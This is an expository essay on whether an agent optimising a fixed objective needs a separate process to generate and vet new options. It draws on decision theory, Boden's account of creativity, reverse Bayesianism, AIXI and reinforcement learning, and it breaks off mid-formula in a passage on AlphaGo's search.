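# Whether an agent that optimises a fixed objective needs a separate way to generate and vet new options

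## Objectives, options and what counts as new

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a system that compares the courses of action open to it and takes the one that ranks highest under its objective. It needs candidates to compare, such as moves for a chess program or molecules for a chemist looking for a drug. The question is whether an agent with a fixed objective can supply good new candidates simply by optimising, or whether it needs one process to propose them and another to test them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied this question within their own fields, often using different words for the same things.

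Much of the theory of choice starts from a given set of options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, complain that in most experiments on decision-making, researchers give people a set of buttons, objects or solutions and record which one they pick. But someone who has just missed a train has to work out what she could do until the next one before she can choose.

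### The parts of a choice

An agent is anything that chooses and acts: a person, a firm, a robot, a program. Its objective is the function by which it ranks outcomes. An option is a course of action it can consider, from a single move to a long plan, and the option set, written A, holds all the options among which it makes a given choice. The orthodox rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out at length, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. In symbols, the agent picks the a in A that maximises

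EV(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability the agent assigns to s, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s under the agent's objective.

The encyclopedia's example is a walk in uncertain weather; the numbers here are invented. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, any walk with an umbrella 8, and a soaking 0, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected value of 8, so the agent takes it. Now suppose that waiting an hour for the rain to pass would have been worth 9. An agent that has not thought of waiting will not choose it, however carefully it calculates, because A is an input to the formula.

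Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, applies a version of the same picture to a sequence of decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, selects one of the actions available there, then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can in the long run. It learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, which is usually a probability distribution over actions.

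Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. An objective is fixed in this sense if nothing the agent learns can change it, though the agent's estimates of which actions lead to reward can change with experience. The agent may know exactly how the reward works and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

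A fixed objective can specify what an agent should achieve and leave the agent to find out how. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and lose the game. Any new options would be part of how the agent achieves the objective.

### What a fixed option set is

People who argue about whether an optimiser can invent anything often say that its option set is fixed. This can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in how much invention they allow.

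An agent's options can be a short written list. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. When its battery is high, it can only search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, it can also go back to recharge. The designers left recharging off the high-battery list because it would always be foolish there, so a person had already weighed some options before the robot made its first choice. An agent with a list like this can get better at choosing from it, but it will never do anything that isn't on it.

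It can also mean a fixed list of primitive actions, the smallest steps an agent can take, from which it builds plans. What counts as smallest is the designer's decision. In Sutton and Barto's account an action can be anything from the voltage applied to a motor in a robot's arm to the choice of whether to go to graduate school. A simple case is the grid that Sutton and Barto use in *Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent can move north, south, east or west. That makes four primitive actions. Let the agent take 20 steps, and the number of different plans is 4 multiplied by itself 20 times:

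4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. None of these plans stands on any list. The designer wrote down four words and a rule for stringing them together. A clerk who wrote out one plan a second would need about 35,000 years to finish, while a computer that checked a million a second would be done in under two weeks. Double the length of the plan to 40 steps and the total rises to roughly 1.2 × 10^24, which would keep the same computer busy for some 38 billion years. Checking everything is then out of the question, and some process has to settle which tiny fraction of the plans the agent ever looks at.

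How much real variety there is among those plans depends on the objective. On an open grid, all 1.1 trillion of the 20-step plans end on one of 441 squares. Most of them are effectively duplicates if the objective scores only the final square, but hardly any are if it scores the route, for example by the picture the path traces. Even so, the sequence is a better place to look for novelty than the single step. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) translates a theory of creativity into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. It sets single actions aside because an agent would soon exhaust a small set of them, and examines states, transitions and whole trajectories instead.

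In a very broad sense, an agent's options are everything it could ever do. Kalis and colleagues call this the range of possibilities, meaning the action sequences that are physically possible for an agent in the actual world. Some theorists go further, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of choice remains the best known in economics. He defined an act as any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. The umbrella example has two states (rain and no rain) and three kinds of walk, so there are nine such acts. One of them gives a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could choose to do this.

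A set of this kind is fixed only in a trivial sense, because anything an inventor comes up with was already in it. Doctors had always been physically able to wash their hands before delivering a child, but few saw this as a way to prevent childbed fever until Ignaz Semmelweis argued for it in the nineteenth century. Kalis and colleagues therefore define an option as a representation in the agent's mind of an action it is considering. An option in this sense may also be impossible to carry out, as when someone plans to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed.

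The word "option" can be confusing because, in reinforcement learning, it is also a technical term for a reusable sequence of primitive actions treated as one step. For example, "making dinner" covers chopping an onion and fetching the butter. "Macro-action" is a safer name for such a sequence.

### New, and worth having

The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) illustrates the distinction with Newton's discovery of the calculus, which was a creative feat even if Leibniz discovered it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, so Boden treats P-creativity as the thing to explain.

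For optimisers too, the main question is how an agent comes to have an option that it did not have before. Whether somebody else already had it is a separate question. But an idea can be new to someone who merely copied it, such as a pupil who copies the calculus out of a book. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's view that creativity requires originality, meaning that the creator reached the idea independently and did not copy it. Anyone who credits a machine with a new option has to rule out copying in the same way, which is hard for a system trained on a large part of the world's text.

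Novelty alone is easy to produce. A plan drawn at random from the 1.1 trillion is very probably one that no one has ever carried out, and just as probably one that moves about the grid to no purpose. Kant acknowledged in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". Psychologists' standard definition of creativity therefore requires value as well as novelty. Boden adds surprise, and Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) note in *Creativity in AI* that these three criteria are close to those of the United States Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious.

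Critics deny that a creative product must be valuable, since a swindler's accounting or a murder can be creative without being good. Some philosophers answer that the product need only be an effective means to its intended end, even if that end is immoral. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject this requirement too. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to be useful for torture, and they still call it creative. This dispute matters less for an agent with a fixed objective than it does for art, because the objective supplies a standard of value. A good new option is one that the agent did not have before and whose results rank higher under the objective than those of the options it had. This is close to the "effective means" view and shares its weakness, since the option may be dreadful by anyone else's standards.

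### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden also sorted creative ideas by how they come about. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three routes.

Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. A computer can put stored ideas side by side indefinitely, but Boden thinks it is difficult to generate and prune the combinations so that a decent share of them are interesting. For this reason, she thinks combination is the hardest of the three for a machine, though it comes most easily to people.

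Exploring means finding what the rules of an accepted style of thought allow. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space. English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used that freedom when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Some spaces have more left to find than others. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden contrasts noughts and crosses, where players have made every possible move countless times, with chess, where the possibilities are finite but astronomically many.

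Transforming a space changes its rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Nineteenth-century chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that in benzene the string closes into a ring, and this idea led to a whole branch of chemistry.

As Boden admits, the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since any change of rule, however slight, allows something that was impossible before. The border also depends on the level of description. When Arnold Schoenberg stopped requiring a piece to begin and end in the same key, he transformed the style of Western music. But at the level of which notes to write down, he was exploring a space that had existed for generations, because he used the notes already on the piano. A fixed list of primitive actions therefore does not by itself stop an agent from transforming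 a style.

How new an agent's options can be depends on how fine-grained its primitive actions are. Ismayilzada and colleagues report a ranking by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that puts a new mixture of known chess strategies at the bottom, an unprecedented chess move in the middle and the invention of chess itself at the top. An agent whose primitive actions are legal chess moves can never reach the top. One whose primitive actions are keystrokes could type out the rules of a new game, although nothing so far gives a reason to expect that it would.

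### What "separate" could mean

The claim that an optimiser needs a separate source of options can mean at least three things. Each involves a generator (whatever produces candidate options) and an evaluator (whatever scores or rejects them).

On the mildest reading, generating and evaluating options are two roles within one process. An agent has to produce candidates and weigh them, but a single mechanism may do both, perhaps at the same time. People seem to work partly like this. Kalis and colleagues observe that nobody deciding what to do next starts by listing options such as standing on her head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. The options that come to mind already reflect some evaluation, although most models of decision-making put evaluation in a later stage.

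A stronger claim is that the two roles need separate components, so that an engineer could inspect or replace one without changing the other. Boden's 2010 essay describes art programs of this type. The program randomly changes its own drawing rules and produces a batch of images, and a person picks the ones from which the program breeds the next batch. A person does the selecting because nobody had managed to state aesthetic standards clearly enough for a program to apply them. Biochemists who use the same method to design drug molecules can often state their selection criteria, and then the program does the selecting too.

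The strongest claim is that good new options have to come from a source that does not serve the objective, such as chance, curiosity, play or some other goal. The art programs also meet this condition, because they change their drawing rules at random, which makes it easy to confuse this claim with the previous one. Yet either can hold without the other. A publisher's commissioning editors and its sales committee are separate bodies, but both work for the publisher's profit. Conversely, a single policy that takes a random action one time in ten has no second component, but the objective does not affect which random actions it takes. This is the simplest form of exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their results. Whether such exploration is independent of the objective is still arguable, since a designer usually adds the randomness because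 it raises reward in the long run. In that case the objective explains why the agent explores, even though chance determines what it tries.

An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. Suppose a philosopher shows that no agent can choose an option before something has brought it to mind. That proves there are two roles, but a single neural network could fill both, and the objective could still have shaped every option that came to mind. Or suppose an engineer finds that a program with a proposer and a separate checker solves more problems than the same program without the checker. This is good evidence that two components help on those problems. To show that the agent needs both, she would have to rule out a single component that does as well. Her result also does not show whether the proposer must pursue a different objective.

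## The argument that choosing cannot create options

The simplest case for a separate source of options takes three lines:

1. Maximisation returns a member of the set it starts with.
2. A new option is not a member of that set.
3. So something other than maximisation must supply any new option.

The first line follows from what maximising means. Changing the objective may change which member of the option set A is chosen, but the choice will always be a member of A. The conclusion follows from the two lines above it. The argument therefore depends on whether a new option really lies outside A, which depends on what kind of set A is.

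If A is a short written list, like the can-collecting robot's, the argument is right, and a person has to add any missing options.

The second line is false if A contains every plan that the agent could build from its primitive actions. On the grid, for example, A would already contain all 1.1 trillion plans. The second line is also false if A contains everything physically possible, since hand-washing was physically possible before Semmelweis thought of it.

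A defender can rescue the second line by taking A to be the options that the agent has in mind, which is how Kalis and colleagues use the word. A new option is then outside A by definition, and the conclusion is true: something has to bring it to mind. But that something can be quite humble. Take the walker with the umbrella, whose best known option is worth 8. Suppose she reckons that a few minutes' thought would cost 0.1 and has a one in five chance of turning up an option worth 9. Thinking is then worth

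0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 8 − 0.1 = 8.1

so a maximiser in her position will stop and think. Her objective explains why she looks for more options and when, but she still has to find one. A second round of maximising could choose the best way of looking. The ways of looking also form a set, however, and she cannot go on choosing how to choose for ever. Sooner or later some procedure has to run and produce candidates. On the grid, counting through the plans in order would do.

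Read this way, the argument establishes only that generating and choosing are different roles. Several writers have tried to get more out of it.

### Guesses that updating cannot supply

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch applies the argument to beliefs. He imagines one of our distant ancestors watching another cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To imitate this, the observer must guess the purpose of these actions. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, cannot produce such guesses and can "only fine-tune—or, at best, choose among—existing ones".

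The rule itself makes this clear. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses the observer already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has two, decoration and a water trough, and thinks them equally likely. Kindling in the groove would be a 1 per cent chance if the man were decorating the wood and a 3 per cent chance if he were making a trough. The observer updates to 25 per cent for decoration and 75 per cent for the trough. The right answer, that the man is making a fire, gets nothing because it was never in the sum. The arithmetic does contain a warning, since the observer had expected to see kindling only 2 per cent of the time. A surprise of that size is a good reason to look for another explanation, but it does not provide one.

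Deutsch's other example is chess. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too large to search in full. He holds that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to branches likely to lead to a win. A person at the board can also choose not to win, play for the most interesting position or invent a new game. A chess program cannot consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks this inability is the means by which it plays chess.

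The chess example supports the argument less than it seems to. Losing on purpose and playing for interest both consist of legal moves, which the program can make but has no reason to. Only inventing a new game lies outside its option set. The part of a chess program that decides which branches to examine is also effectively a generator of options, and by Deutsch's own account, engineers improved it by tying it more closely to the objective. In chess, at least, a generator that serves only the objective can produce good candidates.

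Deutsch also accepts that people seek understanding by searching a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, and that the searcher could be a deterministic program. He objects to designers closing off most of that space beforehand and to their fixing what the search is for. The second objection is about objectives, not options. So he claims that Bayesian updating does not produce new guesses, not that no computation can. His claim is correct whenever the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

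### When the list of acts grows

Decision theorists say that an agent with an incomplete list of possibilities has limited awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who lacks the concept, or has merely forgotten it for a moment, is unaware in this sense.

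They take an example from Australia in the 1920s, where prickly pear, a cactus from abroad, was spreading out of control. A conservationist thinks she can either release a moth that may eat the cactus or go on uprooting it by hand. She has not thought of spraying it with chemicals. Nor has she considered that the moth might eat native plants instead. (In the event the moth did eradicate the cactus.)

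The usual rule for learning does not help her. If she learns that A is true, her new probability for B should be P(A & B) / P(A), which presupposes that A and B already have probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that becoming aware of something changes the space of possibilities, by refinement or by expansion. Suppose a film-goer has been wondering whether tonight's film is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard, she refines her possibilities, because each one splits in two. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she expands them, because the old ones did not cover everything.

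In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for such cases. They define a state of the world as a full account of what each available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible outcomes each make 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding a third act makes 8, because each old state splits in two, one for each possible outcome of the new act. Adding a third outcome instead would make 9, because each of the two acts could then end in three ways. Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires the agent to keep the relative probabilities of her old states unchanged.

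Suppose the conservationist cares only about whether the cactus goes (worth 1) or thrives (worth 0). The probabilities in this table are invented. At first she has the four states on the left. Then she thinks of spraying, and judges that it has a 90% chance of working, whatever the other two methods would do.

| What the old acts would do | Before | After: spraying works | After: spraying fails |
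|---|---|---|---|
| Moth and uprooting both work | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only the moth works | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only uprooting works | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Neither works | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The two new figures in each row add up to the old one, so "only the moth works" is still five times as likely as "only uprooting works". The expected value is still 0.6 for the moth and 0.2 for uprooting. Spraying has an expected value of 0.9, so she sprays.

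The nine-in-ten figure is her own judgement, though. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the total for each row but leaves her to divide it between the last two columns, and a more pessimistic division would have put spraying last. The theory also doesn't explain how she thought of spraying, because Karni and Vierø suppose that someone discovers a new act and work out what should follow.

Karni and Vierø's theory establishes that an option set can grow while the objective stays fixed. One of their axioms requires the agent to keep the same ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes as she learns about new acts. Many inventions fit this description. Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. People already knew about electricity and explosions, as Karni and Vierø observe, and they gained a new way to produce them.

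Steele and Stefánsson criticise reverse Bayesianism, arguing that growing awareness can change how the old possibilities relate to one another, so there is no clear line between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it does not. Suppose the thought of spraying reminds the conservationist that farmers have sprayed this land for years. She may now suspect that the residue will kill the moths, and "only the moth works" should then become less probable relative to "only uprooting works". In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to the philosopher Anna Mahtani's counterexamples by having the agent first revise what she is aware of and then extend her beliefs to cover it. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) allows the agent to drop her old probabilities altogether if she had too little confidence in them.

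All of these are accounts of what to believe once the new possibility has turned up. The closest the literature comes to addressing the time before that is Steele and Stefánsson's observation that an agent cannot foresee what she will become aware of, but can learn to recognise situations in which she is probably missing something. That would justify the walker in stopping to think, but it would not identify what she was missing.

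### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, draw a much stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can find a truly new option. Their argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step, for instance, affords climbing. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another. The fact that it can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack a coconut. The paper argues that an algorithm is limited to deductions from the categories its designers gave it, so it can only recombine what is already there, whereas even simple organisms find new uses.

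They test this on a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They grant that a planner could work out how to open a coconut on an engine block if it were given three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, breakable things break when they strike such corners, and coconuts are breakable. They do not count this as discovery because the answer was implicit in the premises. Yet none of these facts is about using an engine block on a coconut, and the same kind of information would also yield a way to open walnuts on an anvil. A designer does not have to list the uses of things if she can describe the things in terms that imply their uses.

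If being implicit in the premises disqualifies a result, it also disqualifies every theorem in mathematics. Roli and colleagues agree that proofs are deductive but deny that mathematicians find them by algorithmic search. They cite Andrew Wiles, but his description of his work on Fermat's last theorem sounds much like a search. He compared it to stumbling around one dark room after another until he found the light switch in each.

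Their comparison with LEGO is more persuasive. The bricks fit together in a vast but well-defined number of ways, but once sticky tape and a cutter are added, nobody can say beforehand what the pieces will be. Similarly, a planner's description of the world can leave out the property that matters. If it covers hardness but not heat, the planner will never suggest frying eggs on the engine block. This limits any agent that plans entirely inside a model. A robot is in a better position because it acts on the engine block itself, which gets hot whether or not the program represents heat.

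Roli and colleagues deny that a body makes this much difference. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only the engine block as a tool. They argue that random movements might bring it up against a sharp corner, but it could not tell useful steps from useless ones before the nut opened, so finding a method with several steps would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This is a fair claim about how long the search would take where nothing rewards the early steps, but it does not show that the search must fail. A robot that can detect an open coconut will also recognise success by a method that nobody listed.

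Roli and colleagues find support in simulations of evolution such as Avida, where small programs compete and reproduce. Some of these programs have evolved into parasites and predators, but the researchers report that simulations of this kind always tend to get stuck at some level of complexity. They attribute this to the simulation's fixed categories. They may be right, but a world that is too simple or a run that is too short could have the same effect.

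This argument rests on a claim about goals. Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm cannot want anything, so nothing in its surroundings is relevant to it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, similarly argues that living things can set goals because they manufacture themselves. Even if this is true, it does not settle what an agent can find when somebody else has set its goal.

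Roli and colleagues conclude that a computer could not do everything that organisms do. Deutsch, by contrast, maintains that all thinking is computation, so any universal computer with enough speed and memory could think. If he is right, whatever gives people new options is an algorithm, and Roli and colleagues' general claim is false. The engine block example does not settle the disagreement, because not knowing all the uses of an engine block is compatible with either view.

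### Four parts and three ways to fail

A formal theory of creativity gives a more exact way to ask what a search is missing. Geraint Wiggins published the Creative Systems Framework in 2006 to put Boden's ideas into mathematics, and Graeme Ritchie simplified it in 2012. In the version that Lahikainen and colleagues use, a creative system has four parts:

- a space P of candidates that it could represent;
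- an acceptability function N, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a candidate fits the accepted style;
- an evaluation function V, which scores from 0 to 1 how good a candidate is;
- a traversal strategy Q, which takes the system from the candidates it has to further ones, starting if need be from a blank canvas.

The candidates whose acceptability exceeds a threshold α make up what Boden calls the conceptual space:

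C = {c in P : N(c) > α}

Wiggins calls a system's failure to come up with anything good "uninspiration" and distinguishes three kinds, which the grid can illustrate if the agent's objective is to reach a hut. In hopeless uninspiration, P contains nothing of value, as when the hut is 25 squares away and the agent may take only 20 steps. In conceptual uninspiration, C contains nothing of value. For example, there may be a 20-step route to the hut, but only across a lawn that the agent's rules put out of bounds. In generative uninspiration, the traversal never reaches anything valuable, as when a permitted route runs west but the agent only tries plans that go north or east.

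The three-line argument is right about the hut 25 squares away. No search through the 20-step plans can find one that reaches it, so somebody has to lengthen the plans. But when the agent never turns west, the good plan is already in the set. A different way of searching would find it, so the argument proves only that the current search is poor.

A traversal can also reach concepts outside the conceptual space, which Wiggins calls an aberration. An aberration is perfect if all of these concepts are valuable, productive if some are, and pointless if none are. A productive aberration gives the system a reason to change its rules.

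The framework defines traversal and evaluation as separate parts, so it cannot be evidence that an agent needs to separate them. It also doesn't make the generator independent of the objective, since the traversal strategy may use the evaluation function. In *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework*, Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo criticise Wiggins for leaving traversal as a black box. They model it as a loop in which the agent observes where it is, assesses how well it is doing, narrows its actions to the relevant ones, predicts their results, then chooses one and carries it out. The agent alternates between generating and vetting at every step, much as people seem to.

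Lahikainen and colleagues applied the framework to a reinforcement-learning agent as the creative system. Such an agent works in a Markov decision process, the loop of states, actions and rewards that Sutton and Barto describe. Lahikainen's team listed eleven things that might count as a candidate, from single actions to whole learning algorithms, and worked out three in detail. The kinds of creativity open to the agent depend on which of these is treated as the candidate.

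| What counts as a candidate | Exploring | Changing the conceptual space | Changing the traversal | Aberrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Finding new states with high estimated value | Not possible for the agent | A new policy reaches new valued states | None |
| Transition (state, action, next state) | Finding new transitions with high reward | A new policy makes new rewarding transitions probable enough to join the space | A new policy finds new rewarding transitions | Improbable transitions |
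| Trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) | Finding new trajectories that end in a state of high estimated value | A new policy makes new valued trajectories probable enough to join the space | A new policy finds new valued trajectories | Improbable trajectories |

When candidates are states, the conceptual space is the set of states in the environment, which the agent cannot alter. For transitions and trajectories, acceptability is the candidate's probability under the agent's current policy, so the space can change as the agent learns. Lahikainen and colleagues disregard changes to the states, actions, transition probabilities or reward, because the agent does not control them. Transformation, the kind of creativity that Boden considers deepest, then amounts to learning a new policy, which an ordinary learner with a fixed reward and fixed primitive actions can do.

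This result depends on treating the improbable as outside the space. Suppose an agent on the grid starts by moving at random, and α is one in a million. Any plan of ten steps has a probability of 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576, so every plan of ten steps or more starts outside the agent's conceptual space. If training makes one of them likely, the agent has transformed its space, although it could have produced the same plan by luck before training. Lahikainen and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of the thresholds still needs study. They also note a mismatch with Wiggins, who lets the space change while the traversal stays the same, whereas a single policy determines both in their versions for transitions and trajectories.

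They set aside the version in which the candidates are whole policies. Programs for solving Markov decision processes already discover new and valuable policies, and this looked to them like a search at a higher level. Wiggins had described transformation the same way, as a search through possible rules and traversal strategies instead of through ideas. His higher-level search has the same four parts as the one below it, so it also needs a traversal strategy, just as the walker who chooses how to think still has to do some thinking.

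### An agent that considers everything

People ordinarily use "discovery" to mean finding something that was already there. If a theorem has a proof in some formal system, a clerk who wrote out every string of symbols in order of length and checked each one against the rules would eventually find a proof. That proof belonged to a well-defined set before he began, but it would still be new to everyone. In the same way, a plan that belongs to an implicit set can still be called new if the agent did not have it before.

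In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this idea to its limit with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible sequence of actions. It predicts the results of each sequence using every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest expected total reward.

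AIXI has no part that proposes plans, because it already considers every plan. It also doesn't need a source of new hypotheses, because every computable hypothesis has some weight from the start and updating only shifts the weights. So if the world is computable, no hypothesis is missing and Deutsch's objection to Bayesian updating does not apply.

But the required computation is impossible. If the agent on the grid can see one of two things after each of its 20 moves, it has 8^20 branches to consider, about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that checked a million a second would need about 36,500 years. Weighing up every program is even harder, because it requires knowing which programs will ever produce an output. No computer can work that out in general, so nobody can build AIXI. Hutter also described a restricted version that uses only programs up to length l and running time t, but its computing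 time for each move still grows in proportion to t × 2^l. When l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text storage, 2^l is already more than 10^30.

AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that maximising a fixed objective cannot, even in principle, produce a new option. A buildable agent must choose which plans to examine, but it needs outside help only when no combination of its primitive actions would work, as with the chess program that cannot invent a new game.

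## How reward learning finds behaviour nobody listed

A reinforcement learner tries some plans and shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward, so nobody has to list the plans in advance. In *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that has to leave a room with the lights off. The lights stay off only while something presses a switch, and the robot knows only how to move to a place and how to push a box to an empty place. A planner limited to those two actions fails because neither is defined as pressing a switch. A learner could push the box around until it happened to land on the switch. Gizzi and colleagues warn that this kind of exploration can take a prohibitive amount of computing in larger worlds, so its usefulness depends heavily on finding ways to shorten the search.

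### Chance, and how long it takes

The simplest source of new behaviour is a policy that does not always do the same thing. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to an output a, which may be one move or a whole sequence, and r(a) for the reward that a earns. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) · r(a). Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises J fastest:

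∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters. Each output's contribution is weighted by its probability. In practice, the program samples outputs from the policy instead of computing the whole sum. It checks the reward for each one and makes the high-reward outputs more likely. An output with probability zero is never sampled, so no reward, however large, can reinforce it.

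True zeros are rare, though. Many neural networks finish with a softmax, which turns a score h(a) for each output into a probability:

π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ e^h(b)

Because e raised to any power is positive, a softmax policy gives some probability to every output it can express, except those the designers rule out, such as illegal moves in a board game. In practice, the time it takes to sample an unlikely output limits the agent.

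Suppose one output in a million succeeds and earns 1, and all the others earn 0. The chance that a batch of 1,024 samples contains a success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1024 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. In the other 99.9 per cent of batches every reward is zero and the policy stays as it was. The average wait is a million samples, or 977 batches, and to be 95 per cent sure of a success the agent needs about three million samples. After that things speed up. If one rewarded success raises the output's score by 1, its odds go up by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the next wait drops to roughly 370,000 samples. At that rate the first success takes up nearly two-thirds of the time needed to make the behaviour common.

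The length of the wait depends on how many plans would succeed. Suppose an agent moves at random on the grid and must reach a hut in 20 steps. If the hut is 20 squares due north, one plan in 1.1 trillion works. If it is ten squares north and ten east, 184,756 plans work, or about one in six million.

Training also uses up the randomness it depends on, because every gain in probability for a rewarded action is a loss for the rest. Engineers often slow this down with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out. Entropy is −Σ π(a) · log₂ π(a). Four equally likely moves have an entropy of 2 bits, while a policy that makes one move 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent has only 0.24. The bonus keeps unlikely moves alive, but it pays as much for useless variety as for useful variety. (Curiosity rewards are more selective, since they pay the agent for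 reaching unfamiliar situations.)

### Pieces that carry over

The waiting-time calculation assumes that each output has its own score. In a neural network, however, outputs share parameters, so reinforcing a move in one situation also makes it more likely in similar ones. A plan can therefore become likely before the agent has ever carried it out. For example, an agent may learn to get from the start to a bridge in some episodes, and from the bridge to a hut in other episodes that begin elsewhere. It can then walk the whole route from the start at the first attempt. If the route takes 20 moves and training has raised the probability of each correct move from 0.25 to 0.9, the probability of the full plan rises from one in 1.1 trillion to 12 per cent.

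AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could not have worked without this kind of generalisation. Go has about 10^170 possible board configurations, so a program will rarely meet the same position twice. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on 30 million positions from people's games, which predicted the expert's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen. A second network, trained to predict the winner, at first memorised the games, and its error was 0.37 on new games against 0.19 on the training games. The researchers then took each training position from a different game, which brought the errors to 0.234 and 0.226 respectively.

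A learner can also store a useful sequence of moves as a macro-action. The usual definition, from a 1999 paper by Sutton, Precup and Singh, specifies the situations in which a macro-action can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the condition that ends it. In *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge*, Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2022) had a program find its own macro-actions in a game with ladders, levers, a key and a treasure. The program began with five primitive actions: up, down, left, right and interact. It picked one at random and repeated it until it could go no further or until a new action became possible. For example, if walking right brought it to a ladder, it saved "go right until you can go up" as a macro-action. It found 11 macro-actions this way, without pursuing a goal. When the researchers later asked for the treasure, an ordinary planner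 produced a 33-step plan that fetched it and brought it home.

There are about 10^34 possible sequences of 33 steps chosen from 11 macro-actions. The primitive actions move only two to four pixels each, and if the same journey took 200 of them, there would be about 10^140 possible sequences. Macro-actions make certain plans short, and a search tends to find short plans first. They don't add any destinations that primitive actions couldn't reach, and they rule some out, because a program limited to macro-actions can't stop halfway along an empty corridor.

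The rule for saving a macro-action did not depend on treasure, so the generator was not directed at the objective. Other methods start from the assigned task and turn its stages, such as picking up the key, into macro-actions. Sartor and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so their result is no evidence that a generator without a goal beats one with a goal. It is good evidence that a generator without a goal can be useful, though they tested only one goal in one game.

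### AlphaGo and move 37

A program that can simulate its world does not have to wait for a lucky move in real play. AlphaGo played out continuations before each move, but a position in Go has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so it could look at only a sliver of them. At each step of a simulated game it took the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

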